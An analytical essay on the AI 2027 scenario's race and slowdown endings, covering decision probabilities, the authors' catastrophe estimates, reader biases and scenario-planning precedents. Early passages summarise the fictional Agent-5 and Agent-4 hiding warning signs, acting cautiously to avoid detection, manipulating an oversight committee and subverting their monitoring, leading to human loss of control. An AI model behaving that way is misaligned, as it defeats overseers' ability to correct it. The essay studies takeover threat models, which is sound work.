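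Dependence of this kind raises the chance that every decision goes well but lowers the chance that at least one does. One good decision can also make another less likely, as when one country's caution tempts its rival to hurry. In the most extreme case, exactly one of the five decisions goes wrong every time, so the chance that all of them go well is zero.

For the race ending, 0.49 is probably too high, because the three later chances are not independent and Agent-5 is manipulating them. The committee trusts Agent-5 in November partly because it decided in October that things were probably fine. Agent-5 also knows what kind of evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure that none appears.

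### The case for a decisive moment

The best argument for treating the vote as special is that a committee that wants to wait and see will have very little time to change its mind. According to the AI Futures Project, December 2027 in the race ending was probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. That is only two months after the vote. At October's speed of 70 times the human rate, OpenBrain makes almost twelve years of algorithmic progress in two months.

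The committee will also have worse evidence later. In October it has the results of the noise tests and the probes, a memo from its own experts, and a public demanding action. After the vote to race, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 behaves more cautiously to avoid proving the worriers right. October may therefore be the last time anyone has both good evidence against the AI and the power to stop it.

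More importantly, the vote affects who really makes the later decisions. By mid-2028 officials still have to approve Agent-5's major plans, but they almost always accept its recommendations, and it has completely subverted the system that monitors it. A decision tree would still show an official making a choice, though the official is no longer much of an obstacle. For example, Agent-5's public release in 2028 comes after people have probably lost control, when the AI is already advising the government. The release therefore matters less than it seems to, though refusing it might have slowed the AI's spread through the economy.

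To see the effect on the numbers, suppose that people take the first chance to stop with probability 0.2, and that each later chance is only a tenth as likely as the one before. The chance that they ever stop is then

1 − 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.22

which is hardly better than having a single chance. Slowing down is different, because a committee that regrets it can start racing again next month at the cost of some of its lead. Racing soon removes the option of slowing down, while slowing down keeps the option of racing for longer.

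This is a strong argument, and it explains why the scenario would fork in October. But it shows that the decisive period is short, not that it contains only one decision. The President refuses the treaty in November, when people could probably still have stopped. Stopping with China would have been safer than stopping alone. OpenBrain could also have refused to use Agent-5 while it still had older models to fall back on.

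The slowdown ending also has a point of no return. When Safer-4 arrives in April 2028, the alignment team has "just one shot to get this right". The scenario describes no vote at this point and says only that OpenBrain continues. According to another appendix, the committee members will most likely also fight out their struggle over who will rule in 2028, though the public may not know the result by 2030.

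The argument also depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI made research three times as fast instead of 70 times, two months would bring six months of progress. The committee would then have time to collect more evidence, and an October vote to race would be much easier to reverse in the new year.

### Three questions about South Africa

Scenario writers have long had a way to show a chain of decisions without writing a story for every combination. In a well-known example from South Africa, 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people wrote four short stories about the country's next ten years. They met at Mont Fleur, near Stellenbosch, for three workshops between September 1991 and March 1992. Nelson Mandela was out of prison, but the white minority still governed, and the first elections open to all races were two years away.

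Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) reprints the group's report, by Pieter le Roux, Vincent Maphai and others, with an introduction by Adam Kahane, who ran the workshops. The group started with 30 possible stories and kept nine that were plausible and consistent, rejecting, for example, one in which the Chinese Red Army helped liberate the country. It then reduced the nine to four.

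A diagram in the report arranges the four stories by asking three questions in order:

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Do the negotiations produce a settlement? | Ostrich: an unrepresentative government hides from reality | Go to the next question |
| Is the transition rapid and decisive? | Lame Duck: a weak coalition can't act | Go to the next question |
| Are the new government's policies sustainable? | Icarus: the government overspends and the economy crashes | Flight of the Flamingos: democracy and shared growth |

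If the group had published only Ostrich and Flamingos, readers would have had a fork much like AI 2027's and might have concluded that a settlement was all the country needed. Lame Duck and Icarus both begin with a settlement and still go wrong. Lame Duck fails because negotiators on both sides protect themselves with vetoes and long delays, and Icarus fails because a popular new government promises more than it can pay for. AI 2027 has no comparable ending in which the committee slows down and loses control anyway.

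Ostrich also has a way back, since the group thought it would most likely lead to a return to the negotiating table, though in a worse political and economic situation. The group wrote the story ten days after white voters had overwhelmingly approved the negotiations, when most observers thought an interim government was only months away, but kept it anyway. By the time the report came out that summer, the group could see parts of Ostrich happening. A single best guess written in March would probably have left them out.

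The project may have influenced politics too. Kahane reports that F. W. de Klerk, then President, responded with "I am not an Ostrich", and that at least one party reconsidered its approach to the talks. He also notes that the new government's cautious spending surprised people, after a group that included left-wing economists had warned about the Icarus scenario. But Kahane was not a neutral judge of his own workshops, and Global Business Network acknowledges that dozens of other forums were meeting at the time. De Klerk's response is evidence that the scenarios reached the top of the government, but not that they changed what the government did.

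AI 2027 could have used the same method with three questions: whether the committee slows down, whether OpenBrain makes its AI safe in time, and whether the people who control the AI give power back to the public. A "no" to the first leads to the race ending, a "no" to the second to a slowdown that fails, and a "no" to the third to permanent rule by a small group. Answering "yes" to all three leads to a future that most people would want. In the existing slowdown ending, the first two answers are "yes" and the third remains open.

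Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, but this method needs only four stories because each "no" ends the questioning. It therefore assumes that one wrong answer decides the outcome. In this version, a committee that races always loses control, so it still leaves out Buterin's possibility of racing and surviving. It also leaves out the November treaty, which would have let people stop after voting to race.

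## What probabilities readers take from two branches

AI 2027 gives no probabilities for its two endings. The committee votes 6–4 in both, for racing in one and for slowing down in the other, so the vote doesn't imply a 60% chance of either. The closest indication is the AI Futures Project's statement that it wrote the race ending as the most plausible path, which implies that racing is more likely but not by how much. Readers who want a number have to get it from interviews with the authors, from other people's summaries, or from the two-ending format.

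### The authors' own odds

In interviews, the authors have given separate estimates of how likely the committee is to race, how likely a catastrophe is, and how likely AI is to advance as fast as it does in the story.

When discussing the vote on AXRP, Filan suggested to Lifland that the team thought the race ending more likely. Lifland didn't dispute this or give a figure, saying only that the authors have different exact probabilities for things going well after a slowdown.

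Kokotajlo gave the best-known estimate of the risk of catastrophe, a "P(doom)" of about 70%, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster, and people disagree about what counts as a disaster. Alexander said in the same episode that his was about 20% and called it the lowest on the team.

Part of that gap may come from the definition. Alexander said his figure leaves out oligarchy, so his 80% chance of survival includes a lot of futures he would hate. Kokotajlo explained his figure by listing what has to go right. America has to do more alignment research without letting China take the lead, and then the powerful people involved have to share power instead of setting up a dictatorship. His 70% may therefore include some futures that Alexander would count as survival. They also disagree about AI itself. Alexander thinks alignment might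 happen more or less by default, and that AIs might give people a way to solve it before they lose control of the AIs.

Alexander thought there was only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as in the scenario, and described its pace as Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own. Kokotajlo's median was already later than the scenario's dates, and in May 2025 he told Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that AI 2027 was "just one particular scenario". Later, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave a median of 2029 for AGI and put 80–90% of his probability on the next ten years or so. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's critique, Harms said that almost nobody associated with AI 2027 expected things to go as fast as depicted.

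These numbers are easy to mix up because Alexander said "20%" twice in one conversation, once about the speed of AI progress and once about the risk of catastrophe. Multiplying the two doesn't give the chance of a catastrophe on the scenario's schedule, because faster progress probably makes a catastrophe more likely. The two figures show only that Alexander's probability for both was between 0 and 20%.

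The odds of the vote can't be worked out from P(doom) either. Let *v* be the chance that the committee races, and let *r* and *s* be the chances of keeping control after racing and after slowing down, as before. If every catastrophe comes by way of such a vote, then

P(doom) = *v*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *s*)

Suppose this equals 0.7. If *r* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.4, then *v* is 0.5, so the vote is equally likely to go either way. If *r* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.9, then *v* is about 0.92, so a race is very likely. These inputs are invented, but both sets are compatible with what Kokotajlo said. In the first case he would be pessimistic mainly about alignment, and in the second mainly about the vote.

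Kokotajlo also took seriously futures that neither ending describes. He told 80,000 Hours that there was maybe a 30% or 40% chance that the current approach to AI would stall over the next few years. He thought the industry might well get past the obstacle within a decade, but he still saw a substantial chance that nothing like the October 2027 vote would happen for years.

### A summary that adds odds

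*AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*, an online guide to the scenario, tells readers that there are two endings, "each with a probability the authors are willing to defend", and that the authors assign approximate probabilities to each branch point. The scenario gives no probabilities at the fork, and the team's explanation of how it wrote the endings contains only the loose ranking above. The guide also says that AI 2027 is not a forecast in the style of Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities of future events, which is hard to reconcile with its claim about probabilities.

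Readers could easily but wrongly assume that the scenario gives each ending a probability, because they remember it being full of precise figures, including percentages, and the website introduces its authors as successful forecasters. Many of those percentages are something other than probabilities, such as the score that the team expected an AI to get on a test.

The guide also changes the endings. In its slowdown, American and Chinese leaders negotiate an international inspection regime, but in AI 2027 the diplomats discuss one and do nothing. Its race stops before anyone learns what Agent-5 will do, but in AI 2027 Agent-5's successor kills almost everyone. Someone who relied on the guide would therefore attach imaginary odds to a safer slowdown and a less deadly race than the ones in AI 2027. A single web page can't show how common the misreading is. The guide does get some things right,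 including that the race ending came first and that neither ending is a recommendation.

### What happens when branches go missing

Even a careful reader who knows that the authors gave no odds might infer some. Psychologists have found that when people judge probabilities from a list of possibilities someone else has drawn up, the list strongly affects their judgments.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". On average, people blamed the seventh branch for 7.8% of failures. Another group saw a shorter diagram without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures in total. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems",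 so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. When the researchers instead removed the other three named branches, the share should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%.

People assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake, though they presumably knew about ignition systems.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. In *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988), Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued that people may stretch the remaining categories to cover the missing causes, for example by putting an ignition fault under another electrical heading. Readers of AI 2027 could reasonably do something similar. If they take the race ending to stand for every future in which people lose control, they should give it a higher probability. But it would be a mistake to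 later treat that probability as the chance of a race between OpenBrain and DeepCent.

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found a different cause in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003). They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The questions are the same, but the first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't), while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Answers to the first leaned towards one half, and answers to the second towards one seventh. This effect, in which probability judgements shift with the number of categories presented, is called partition dependence.

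Fox and Robert Clemen tested the idea further in five studies, reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They think people start by giving every listed category an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. People who knew more about a subject showed less of the bias, but decision analysis experts, who elicit probabilities for a living, still showed some. Fox and Clemen also found that people stretching the meaning of the categories could not explain all of the bias.

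The effect seems robust. In *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field* (2013), Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues found it in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and lose money if they get the odds wrong. It appeared in a laboratory market and in a field experiment on basketball and football that lasted several weeks. Data from existing markets on horse races and economic statistics were also consistent with it.

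People also say "fifty-fifty" when they don't know. Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin examined this in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), after surveys of risk had produced suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. They concluded that many respondents meant they had no idea, and that the answer was more common when people had to produce a number themselves than when they had a scale in front of them. If a survey asked AI 2027's readers for the chance of the race ending and many said 50%, some would mean that the two endings were equally likely and others that they didn't know, a difference that averaging their answers would hide.

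### A simple illustration

Suppose an author thinks a race-like future has a probability of 0.6, a slowdown-like future 0.1 and anything else 0.3. The author writes one story about each of the first two and nothing about the third. The numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that readers are influenced in exactly this way.

A reader who forgets about "anything else" but otherwise agrees with the author will scale up the other two probabilities, which total 0.7, so that they total 1. The race then gets 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and the slowdown gets about 0.14. If the reader also moves these figures halfway towards an even split, the race gets 0.68 and the slowdown 0.32.

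| | Race-like | Slowdown-like | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's belief | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "Anything else" forgotten | 0.86 | 0.14 | none |
| Then averaged with 50–50 | 0.68 | 0.32 | none |
| Three branches, averaged with a third each | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The slowdown's share has more than tripled, and the third class is gone. The race's share has risen only slightly, so readers surveyed only about the race would appear to agree with the author quite well.

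Forgetting the third class makes the reader too sure that either the race or the slowdown will happen, but it keeps the race six times as likely as the slowdown. The pull towards an even split reduces that ratio to about two. The example's weight of a half on the even split is arbitrary, but even with a weight of a fifth, the slowdown would get 0.21, double what the author believes.

The last row of the table shows what an explicit third branch would do. "Anything else" gets nearly its proper share, but the slowdown still gets more than twice its proper share, because an even split among three categories gives it a third. If the author divided "anything else" into three branches of 0.1 each, the even split would be a fifth, and the three together would get 0.45 instead of 0.3. So a scenario's writers affect their readers' odds by how finely they divide the possibilities, even if they never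 mention a number.

A reader who infers a 50% chance of catastrophe from the two endings is too optimistic by 20 percentage points if Kokotajlo's estimate is right, and too pessimistic by 30 if Alexander's is.

### Why detail is persuasive

An added detail can also make a long story feel more likely, especially if it explains the other events, though it can't make the story more likely to come true.

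Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known example is Linda, a clever and outspoken woman who was concerned with social justice as a student. About 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

Another of their experiments is closer to AI 2027. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked 115 professional analysts about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The estimate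 was more than three times as high when the scenario included a reason for the suspension.

AI 2027 gives a cause for nearly every event, as in the chain that leads from the theft of Agent-2 to Agent-4's control of security. Each link makes the next one easier to believe. The slowdown ending works the same way. After a slowdown, people are at least as likely to keep control in some way as they are to keep it through a forced sale of chips and a coup in Beijing, but the detailed version may seem likelier because the reader can see how it would happen.

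Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People tended to think the outcome they had imagined was more likely, as Carroll reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Wright and Goodwin apply this sort of finding to scenario planners in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*. Citing a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, they warn that building a scenario may by itself make people too confident that they can anticipate the future.

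The usual remedy is to describe more than one future. Wright and Goodwin suggest writing several scenarios with different chains of causes, so that no single chain seems inevitable. Hirt and Keith Markman found support for this in *Multiple Explanation* (1995). People who explained how one outcome might happen came to expect it, but explaining a plausible alternative reduced the effect. The slowdown ending had a similar purpose. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team didn't want people to "over-index to one specific story".

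The second ending probably does some good, because if AI 2027 had only the race ending, readers might be even more inclined to treat the whole story as what will happen. But both endings follow the same first two and a half years, so the second one doesn't weaken the impression that the theft, the intelligence explosion and the misaligned Agent-4 are all coming.

### How far this applies to AI 2027's readers

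These experiments all predate AI 2027, so none tested its readers. They give good reasons to expect those readers to make certain mistakes, but they don't show how large the mistakes are.

The participants mostly read a sentence or a diagram and then gave a number. Someone who reads AI 2027 may spend hours on it and argue about it with friends without ever estimating the probability of either ending. Many readers also already have firm opinions about AI, which a story may not change much. A long story also gives a sceptic more to object to. In a one-line scenario about an invasion of Poland, the invasion is the only thing to doubt, but a reader of AI 2027 who finds the robot factories silly may start to doubt everything else.

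There are also reasons to expect larger effects than in the laboratory. Fox and Clemen found more bias among people who knew less about the subject. Car owners have some experience of cars that won't start, but few readers know much about AI research, let alone about what a committee would do with a suspect superhuman AI. The fault tree also had a branch for all other problems, whereas AI 2027 offers readers only two endings.

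Forgetting the other outcomes seems the mistake most likely to carry over, because it only requires people to pay more attention to what is on the page. It is less certain that readers will lean towards 50–50, because the race ending is more famous, and a reader who has heard that AI 2027 predicts doom by 2030 may give that ending a probability far above 50%.

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to read the race ending alone, both endings, or both endings followed by a short list of other outcomes. Before and after reading, everyone would divide 100 points among losing control after a race, losing control after a slowdown, keeping control after either, and no such vote by 2030. If people who read only the two endings gave fewer points to "no such vote" than people who also read the list, the missing branches would explain the difference. A fourth group could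 read both endings with Kokotajlo's and Alexander's probabilities printed at the fork, to test whether the numbers changed readers' answers.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

If readers supply their own odds, the obvious solution is for authors to supply better ones. Climate scientists have argued over whether to do this. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* (2001) that governments need to know how likely a danger is to decide how much to spend on avoiding it. If the experts wouldn't estimate the odds, he argued, the users of the scenarios would make up their own, with less knowledge.

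Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can estimate probabilities by repeating measurements. But emissions depend on what people decide, and nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to count how often they choose coal. A probability, in their view, would only make an expert's opinion look more solid than it was. They worried that this would lead people to dismiss the uncertainty.

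Schneider's fear later came true with RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario from a newer set, which leads to about 5°C of warming by 2100. Its developers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Emissions – the 'Business as Usual' Story Is Misleading* (2020). They put warming under the policies of the time at about 3°C and pointed out that RCP8.5 would need a fivefold increase in coal use. They also argued that presenting the worst case as the expected one can make the problem seem harder to solve than it is.

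Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy countered in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions* (2020) that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%. But a match over the first fifteen years is weak evidence about coal use in 2080. If the scenario had come with a probability, the two sides could have argued about that number.

Readers could also take the race ending as the expected outcome. Whether that would be a mistake depends on which author they ask. Kokotajlo, whose P(doom) is 70%, expects something about as bad as the race ending, but Alexander doesn't. RCP8.5's users mistook an extreme case for the expected one, whereas AI 2027 presents a single best guess even though its authors' estimates of P(doom) differ by 50 percentage points.

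Scenario planners in business have their own reasons for leaving out probabilities. Wright and Goodwin explain that people can learn to estimate them reliably when they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do every day, but nobody gets that practice with unique events. They cite Philip Tetlock's study of roughly 28,000 political and economic predictions, in which experts usually did no better than simple statistical models and were good at explaining away their failures. A forecast can also change the result, as when voters react to a predicted landslide.

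No detailed scenario is likely to come true exactly as written, so "the probability of the race ending" is meaningful only as the probability of a class of futures. Anyone who gives that probability has to define the class, for example by saying whether it includes a race that leaves people alive but powerless, or one in 2035. Otherwise, two people could give the same number and mean different things by it.

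In the method Wright and Goodwin describe, planners avoid using probabilities by testing each of a company's strategies against several futures and looking for a strategy that works in every one. An airline might ask whether its order for new planes makes sense whether fuel is expensive or cheap. This works because the airline doesn't choose the price of fuel. But the two endings of AI 2027 differ in the committee's own choice, so the committee can't test that choice against both. It would need several futures in which it slows down and several in which it races.

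Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that the field should stop treating plausible stories and probabilities as alternatives. That seems right for AI 2027. The objections to false precision are good, but they apply just as much to the numbers the authors gave on podcasts. Printing Kokotajlo's 70% and Alexander's 20% side by side at the fork, with a sentence on what each covers, would have shown readers the team's uncertainty better than a second ending does.

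Some readers might pay little attention to printed odds. In *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decision Makers Varying in Numeracy* (2009), Nathan Dieckmann, Slovic and Ellen Peters gave people made-up intelligence reports about a terrorist attack, containing a story and a stated likelihood. People who were good with numbers paid more attention to the likelihood, and the others paid more attention to the story. A scenario written for a wide audience will have many readers who aren't good with numbers.

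The kind of probability given also matters. A committee member deciding how to vote needs to know how likely catastrophe is under each choice, and the chance that the committee will race doesn't help with that. For AI 2040, the team has given both kinds. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team puts the chance of its recommended plan happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan happens.

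## What policies readers take from the two endings

Readers may take policies as well as probabilities from AI 2027. AI 2027 says that neither ending is a recommendation, but a reader can still infer a plan of action from its forecast in a few easy steps.

### How a forecast becomes advice

Up to October 2027, the reader watches other people make decisions. Then, under the heading "Choose Your Ending", the reader has to press a button to find out what happens. Anyone who has to choose will look for the better option, so the reader starts thinking about what the committee ought to do as well as what it will do.

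The colours of the website's two buttons hint that slowing down is the better choice. The button for slowing down is green and the one for racing is red, the reverse of a traffic light, so most readers will take the colours to mean good and bad rather than speed. The AI Futures Project mentions that the ending it finished first "is now colored red", so the colours may have been an afterthought.

People then survive in the green ending and die in the red one, which confirms the hint. Almost any reader will want the real world to follow the green ending. There is little wrong with that, and the authors also prefer the vote to slow down.

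Readers who want the green ending can make the mistake of wanting everything in it. Real officials could do much of what happens there, and someone in the White House could read it as a list of policies to adopt. The President transfers rivals' computing power to OpenBrain, and the company brings in outside researchers. The Oversight Committee requires all its members to approve any change to the AIs' written principles, and before the 2028 election it gives both major parties the same access to Safer-3's advice.

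A step isn't good advice just because it appears in a story that ends well. The green ending was written on the condition that people keep control, so its happy outcome is no evidence for any particular step. In that ending, the President also chooses to race China in February 2028, and OpenBrain refuses its worried researchers more time in April. A government that copied the ending faithfully would do those things too.

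The summary on the AI 2027 website presents the branch point as a question, "slowdown or race?", and says that the people who decide "stand to lose a lot of power" if they slow down. A reader who presses the green button for the slowdown ending loses nothing. Someone looking for policy advice might therefore learn more from asking who should make such a decision than from asking which way it should go, but the buttons only let readers choose between the two directions.

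Retellings can move from forecast to advice even more directly. An explainer video, transcribed on Coconote, tells viewers that AI 2027 "predicts the extinction of the human race unless we make different choices". The word "unless" turns the forecast into a warning that people should choose differently. The video is right that AI 2027 treats choices as important, but it leaves out that people could make the better choice at the fork and still die.

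### What readers have said

One commentator on AI governance called AI 2027 an "advocacy document" because its structure, a good ending with a green button and a bad one with a red button, pushes readers, intentionally or not, towards two policies: centralising computing power and bringing in outside oversight. The details are concrete enough for particular officials, including Vice President JD Vance, to imagine carrying them out, and Vance has said he read it. The commentator meant much of this as praise, and wished more researchers would put a persuasive story first and their research on a secondary page.

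*LessDoom* is more critical. It describes one ending in which people do what the scenario's authors broadly think is right and get abundance and democracy, and another in which people do what the authors think is wrong and everyone dies. It predicts that most people will ignore the disclaimers and see "a serious policy endorsement". That would matter more if *LessDoom* is also right that the story leaves out the policy's main downside, a Chinese victory.

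Another reader asked what an average person should do after accepting all the premises, and offered some ideas. They were to keep investing in Nvidia and other likely winners, to consider moving to the United States, because Americans would get most of the benefits of a slowdown, and to publicise AI 2027 so that politicians feel more pressure to reach "the slowdown timeline". Only the last idea is about policy, but it treats the green ending as a destination. (The share tip isn't much use in the red one.)

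A fourth reader, who found both endings realistic, asked for a second good ending made up of actions the authors do recommend, so that it wouldn't need a warning. It would keep the race ending's technical assumptions, but policymakers and executives would steer towards safety.

These comments show that some people read the scenario as policy advice, or expect others to, but they don't show how many. The commenters were self-selected, and people who write long comments about AI scenarios probably have stronger opinions than readers who don't comment. Nobody asked them for their views before they read the scenario, so the reader who wants to press politicians may have already wanted a slowdown.

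The comments are also weaker evidence of confusion than they first appear. The governance commentator, the *LessDoom* blogger and the reader who asked for another ending all mention the disclaimers, and two of the three were predicting how other people would react. The online *Teaching Walkthrough* also shows awareness of the disclaimers. Only the reader with the investment ideas seems to have gone straight from the green ending to action.

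People who think the scenario works as advice also disagree about what it advises. One critic argues that readers broadly take it as a warning about competition with China, because the arms race drives so much of the plot. On that reading, the advice is to move faster. A researcher could test how much the presentation matters by randomly showing people the current website, a version with neutral colours or a version without buttons. The researcher would then ask everyone whether the President should force AI companies to sell their computing power, and whether America should slow down if China doesn't.

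### What the authors endorse

The authors think slowing down is the better choice at the fork, but they would not recommend the plan that follows. These views are consistent because slowing down can be better than racing even if the plan for what comes next is a bad one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people keep control with probability 0.1 if the committee races, 0.3 if it slows down and follows the green ending's plan, and 0.6 if it slows down and gets a treaty. Slowing down is better than racing with either plan. But an adviser who recommended the green ending's plan would give up half the chance of keeping control that the treaty offers.

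AI 2027 described the 0.3 plan in great detail and the better plan hardly at all. It linked to an op-ed for a sample of the team's recommendations, but AI 2040 would not appear for another fifteen months. Until then, the green ending was the team's only detailed route to a good outcome.

When asked for a recommended ending, one author briefly outlined the treaty ending that the team had tried and failed to make realistic. People, rather than AIs, would make the treaty. The leading project would bring in the best experts to try many approaches to alignment at once, and no single party would have access to an AI without safeguards. A large part of humanity would then have some say in the AI's goals. Perhaps each person would get a share of the resources in space and be free to trade, with rules against blackmail.

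The reader sensibly suggested putting this outline in the disclaimer as what the authors would actually recommend. A paragraph at the fork would have given readers something besides the two endings to support, and it wouldn't have needed to work as a story. The outline is vague about how to get governments to agree, but readers could have seen that for themselves.

Kokotajlo gave another reason for the second ending when a climate researcher worried in a comment that such scenarios harm people's mental health. He replied that his priority was to work out what the future might look like and communicate it clearly, but that he wanted to help where this didn't compromise that work. He asked for suggestions on how to help people react in a healthy way, and said he hoped the team had already helped by writing the slowdown ending instead of publishing the race ending alone.

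That reason is kind, but it works against the disclaimer. An ending can comfort readers only if they believe something like it could happen, and the more they believe this, the more likely they are to treat the ending as a plan.

### What research on few options suggests

Management researchers have studied what happens when people consider too few options before deciding. The best-known study, *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999), examined 356 decisions by medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, from a hospital's choice of scanner to a company's merger. Nutt interviewed people who had taken part, including the person responsible, and followed each decision for two years. About half the decisions failed, judged mainly by whether the organisation put them to use and kept using them.

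Managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20% of the decisions. When they did, the success rate rose from 56% to 70%. In one of the failures, the head of an air-conditioning firm accepted another company's idea for a solar heat pump. The firm spent eight years trying to make one essential part and never found a suitable material for it. Nobody looked for a different way to heat and cool homes efficiently.

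The difference of 14 percentage points is uncertain. At most 71 of the decisions had several options, so by a rough calculation the true difference could be from about 2 to 26 points. The sample also wasn't random. According to Ohio State University's description of a later version of the database, with 376 decisions, Nutt asked a top official at each organisation to suggest a decision and name two executives who knew about it. Organisations with more time and money may both consider more options and carry out their decisions better. A bad policy would also count as a success if it stayed in force for two years.

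A smaller study, Gemunden and Hauschildt's *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions* (1985), supports the same conclusion. According to a popular summary, *How to make better decisions*, the leaders of a medium-sized technology firm judged their own past decisions, and the share that had turned out really well was six times higher when they had considered two alternatives instead of one. Decisions with four options came out worse, but nishio points out in *Quantity of choices and quality of decision making* that there were only four such decisions, all about very complex problems.

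AI 2027 has two endings, but as a guide to policy they are closer to one option than to two. Nutt thinks several options help because managers can combine their best features and compare a favourite with a serious rival. Nobody will borrow features from the race ending, and it isn't a serious rival because almost any policy looks good compared with extinction.

Marketing researchers call a bad option that makes another look better a decoy. In a test by Dan Ariely, described in Wikipedia's *Decoy effect*, students could choose a subscription to *The Economist*'s website, to the printed magazine for $125, or to both for $125. Nobody chose the printed magazine alone, 84% chose both, and 16% chose the website. When Ariely removed the print-only option, only 32% chose both and 68% chose the website.

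The effect extends beyond magazines. Kaisa Herne reported in *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) that a decoy can make one policy more popular and its competitor less so. The effect persisted when Herne (1999) had people choose between gambles for real money. Simonson found in *Choice Based on Reasons* that it tends to be stronger among people who expect to justify their choice to others, as officials usually do.

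A decoy needs three options, and AI 2027 has two endings. But many readers will already have another policy in mind, such as a treaty with China. Suppose they care about survival and about keeping America's lead:

| | Do people survive? | Does America keep its lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Race ending (the decoy) | No | Yes, until the AIs take over |
| Slowdown ending | Yes | Yes, after a few bad months |
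| Treaty | Yes, if it holds | No, or not for long |

The slowdown ending is better than the race ending on survival and about as good on the lead. The treaty is better on survival but worse on the lead. Ariely's test had the same pattern, where the combination was clearly better than the printed magazine, while the website was cheaper but offered less. The race ending could therefore make the slowdown ending more attractive compared with a treaty, although it doesn't affect which of the two is safer.

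There are reasons to doubt this prediction. Some experiments have found no decoy effect or the reverse, and the effect seems to depend on people seeing clearly that the decoy is worse than one option but not the other. A reader who realizes that a lead is worthless if everyone dies will rank the race ending below both. Simonson's other finding, that products tend to gain customers when they become the compromise in a set of choices, may apply more easily. A four-month slowdown might be far too short, but it looks moderate next to full speed on one side and a long global halt on the other, and moderate options appeal to people who have to defend their decisions.

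### Whether the race ending alone would have misled less

If the scenario had included only the race ending, it would have had no green button and no happy ending for a White House official to copy. Max Harms of MIRI, who considers the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario, might have found that version more accurate.

If the scenario had only the race ending, readers would still have looked for advice in it. That ending implies that the committee should have done something else, and readers would have filled in their own idea of what. Some would have wanted to shut AI down. Others might have concluded that America needs a bigger lead, since OpenBrain raced because DeepCent was close behind. The scenario would have had less influence over the lesson readers took.

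Some readers might also have concluded that nothing would help. In the discussion of a recommended ending, one commenter wrote that many people already feel hopeless and fatalistic about the dire state of the world and need to see a better future they can contribute to. Fatalism would be a misreading too, since the authors think the committee's choice matters.

Publishing only the race ending would probably have misled readers less about which policies the authors favour, but more about whether any policy could work. Wrongly concluding that no policy could work seems worse, because an official who has given up has no reason to listen to someone with a better plan, while one who wrongly admires a forced sale of computing power may still listen. The authors were right to include a hopeful ending, but they should have marked which of its steps they supported.

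### Shell's two routes

The oil company Shell has used scenarios since the 1970s, and in 2008 it published a pair that looks a lot like a race and a slowdown. Like AI 2027, Shell said which scenario it preferred, but much more prominently.

Shell (2008) called the scenarios Scramble and Blueprints. In Scramble, national governments compete to secure energy for themselves and put off dealing with the climate until disasters force them to act. The coal industry doubles in size between 2000 and 2025. In Blueprints, local efforts gradually join up, governments put a price on carbon emissions, and companies develop cleaner technology. In an internal email, reposted on a blog as *Scramble versus Blueprints* (2008), Shell told staff that the world would take "one of two possible routes" and compared Scramble to a race through a mountainous desert in which many will crash. The chief executive, Jeroen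 van der Veer, described Blueprints as "a cautious ride, with some false starts" in an article excerpted in the Resilience Alliance's *Two Energy Futures from Shell Oil*.

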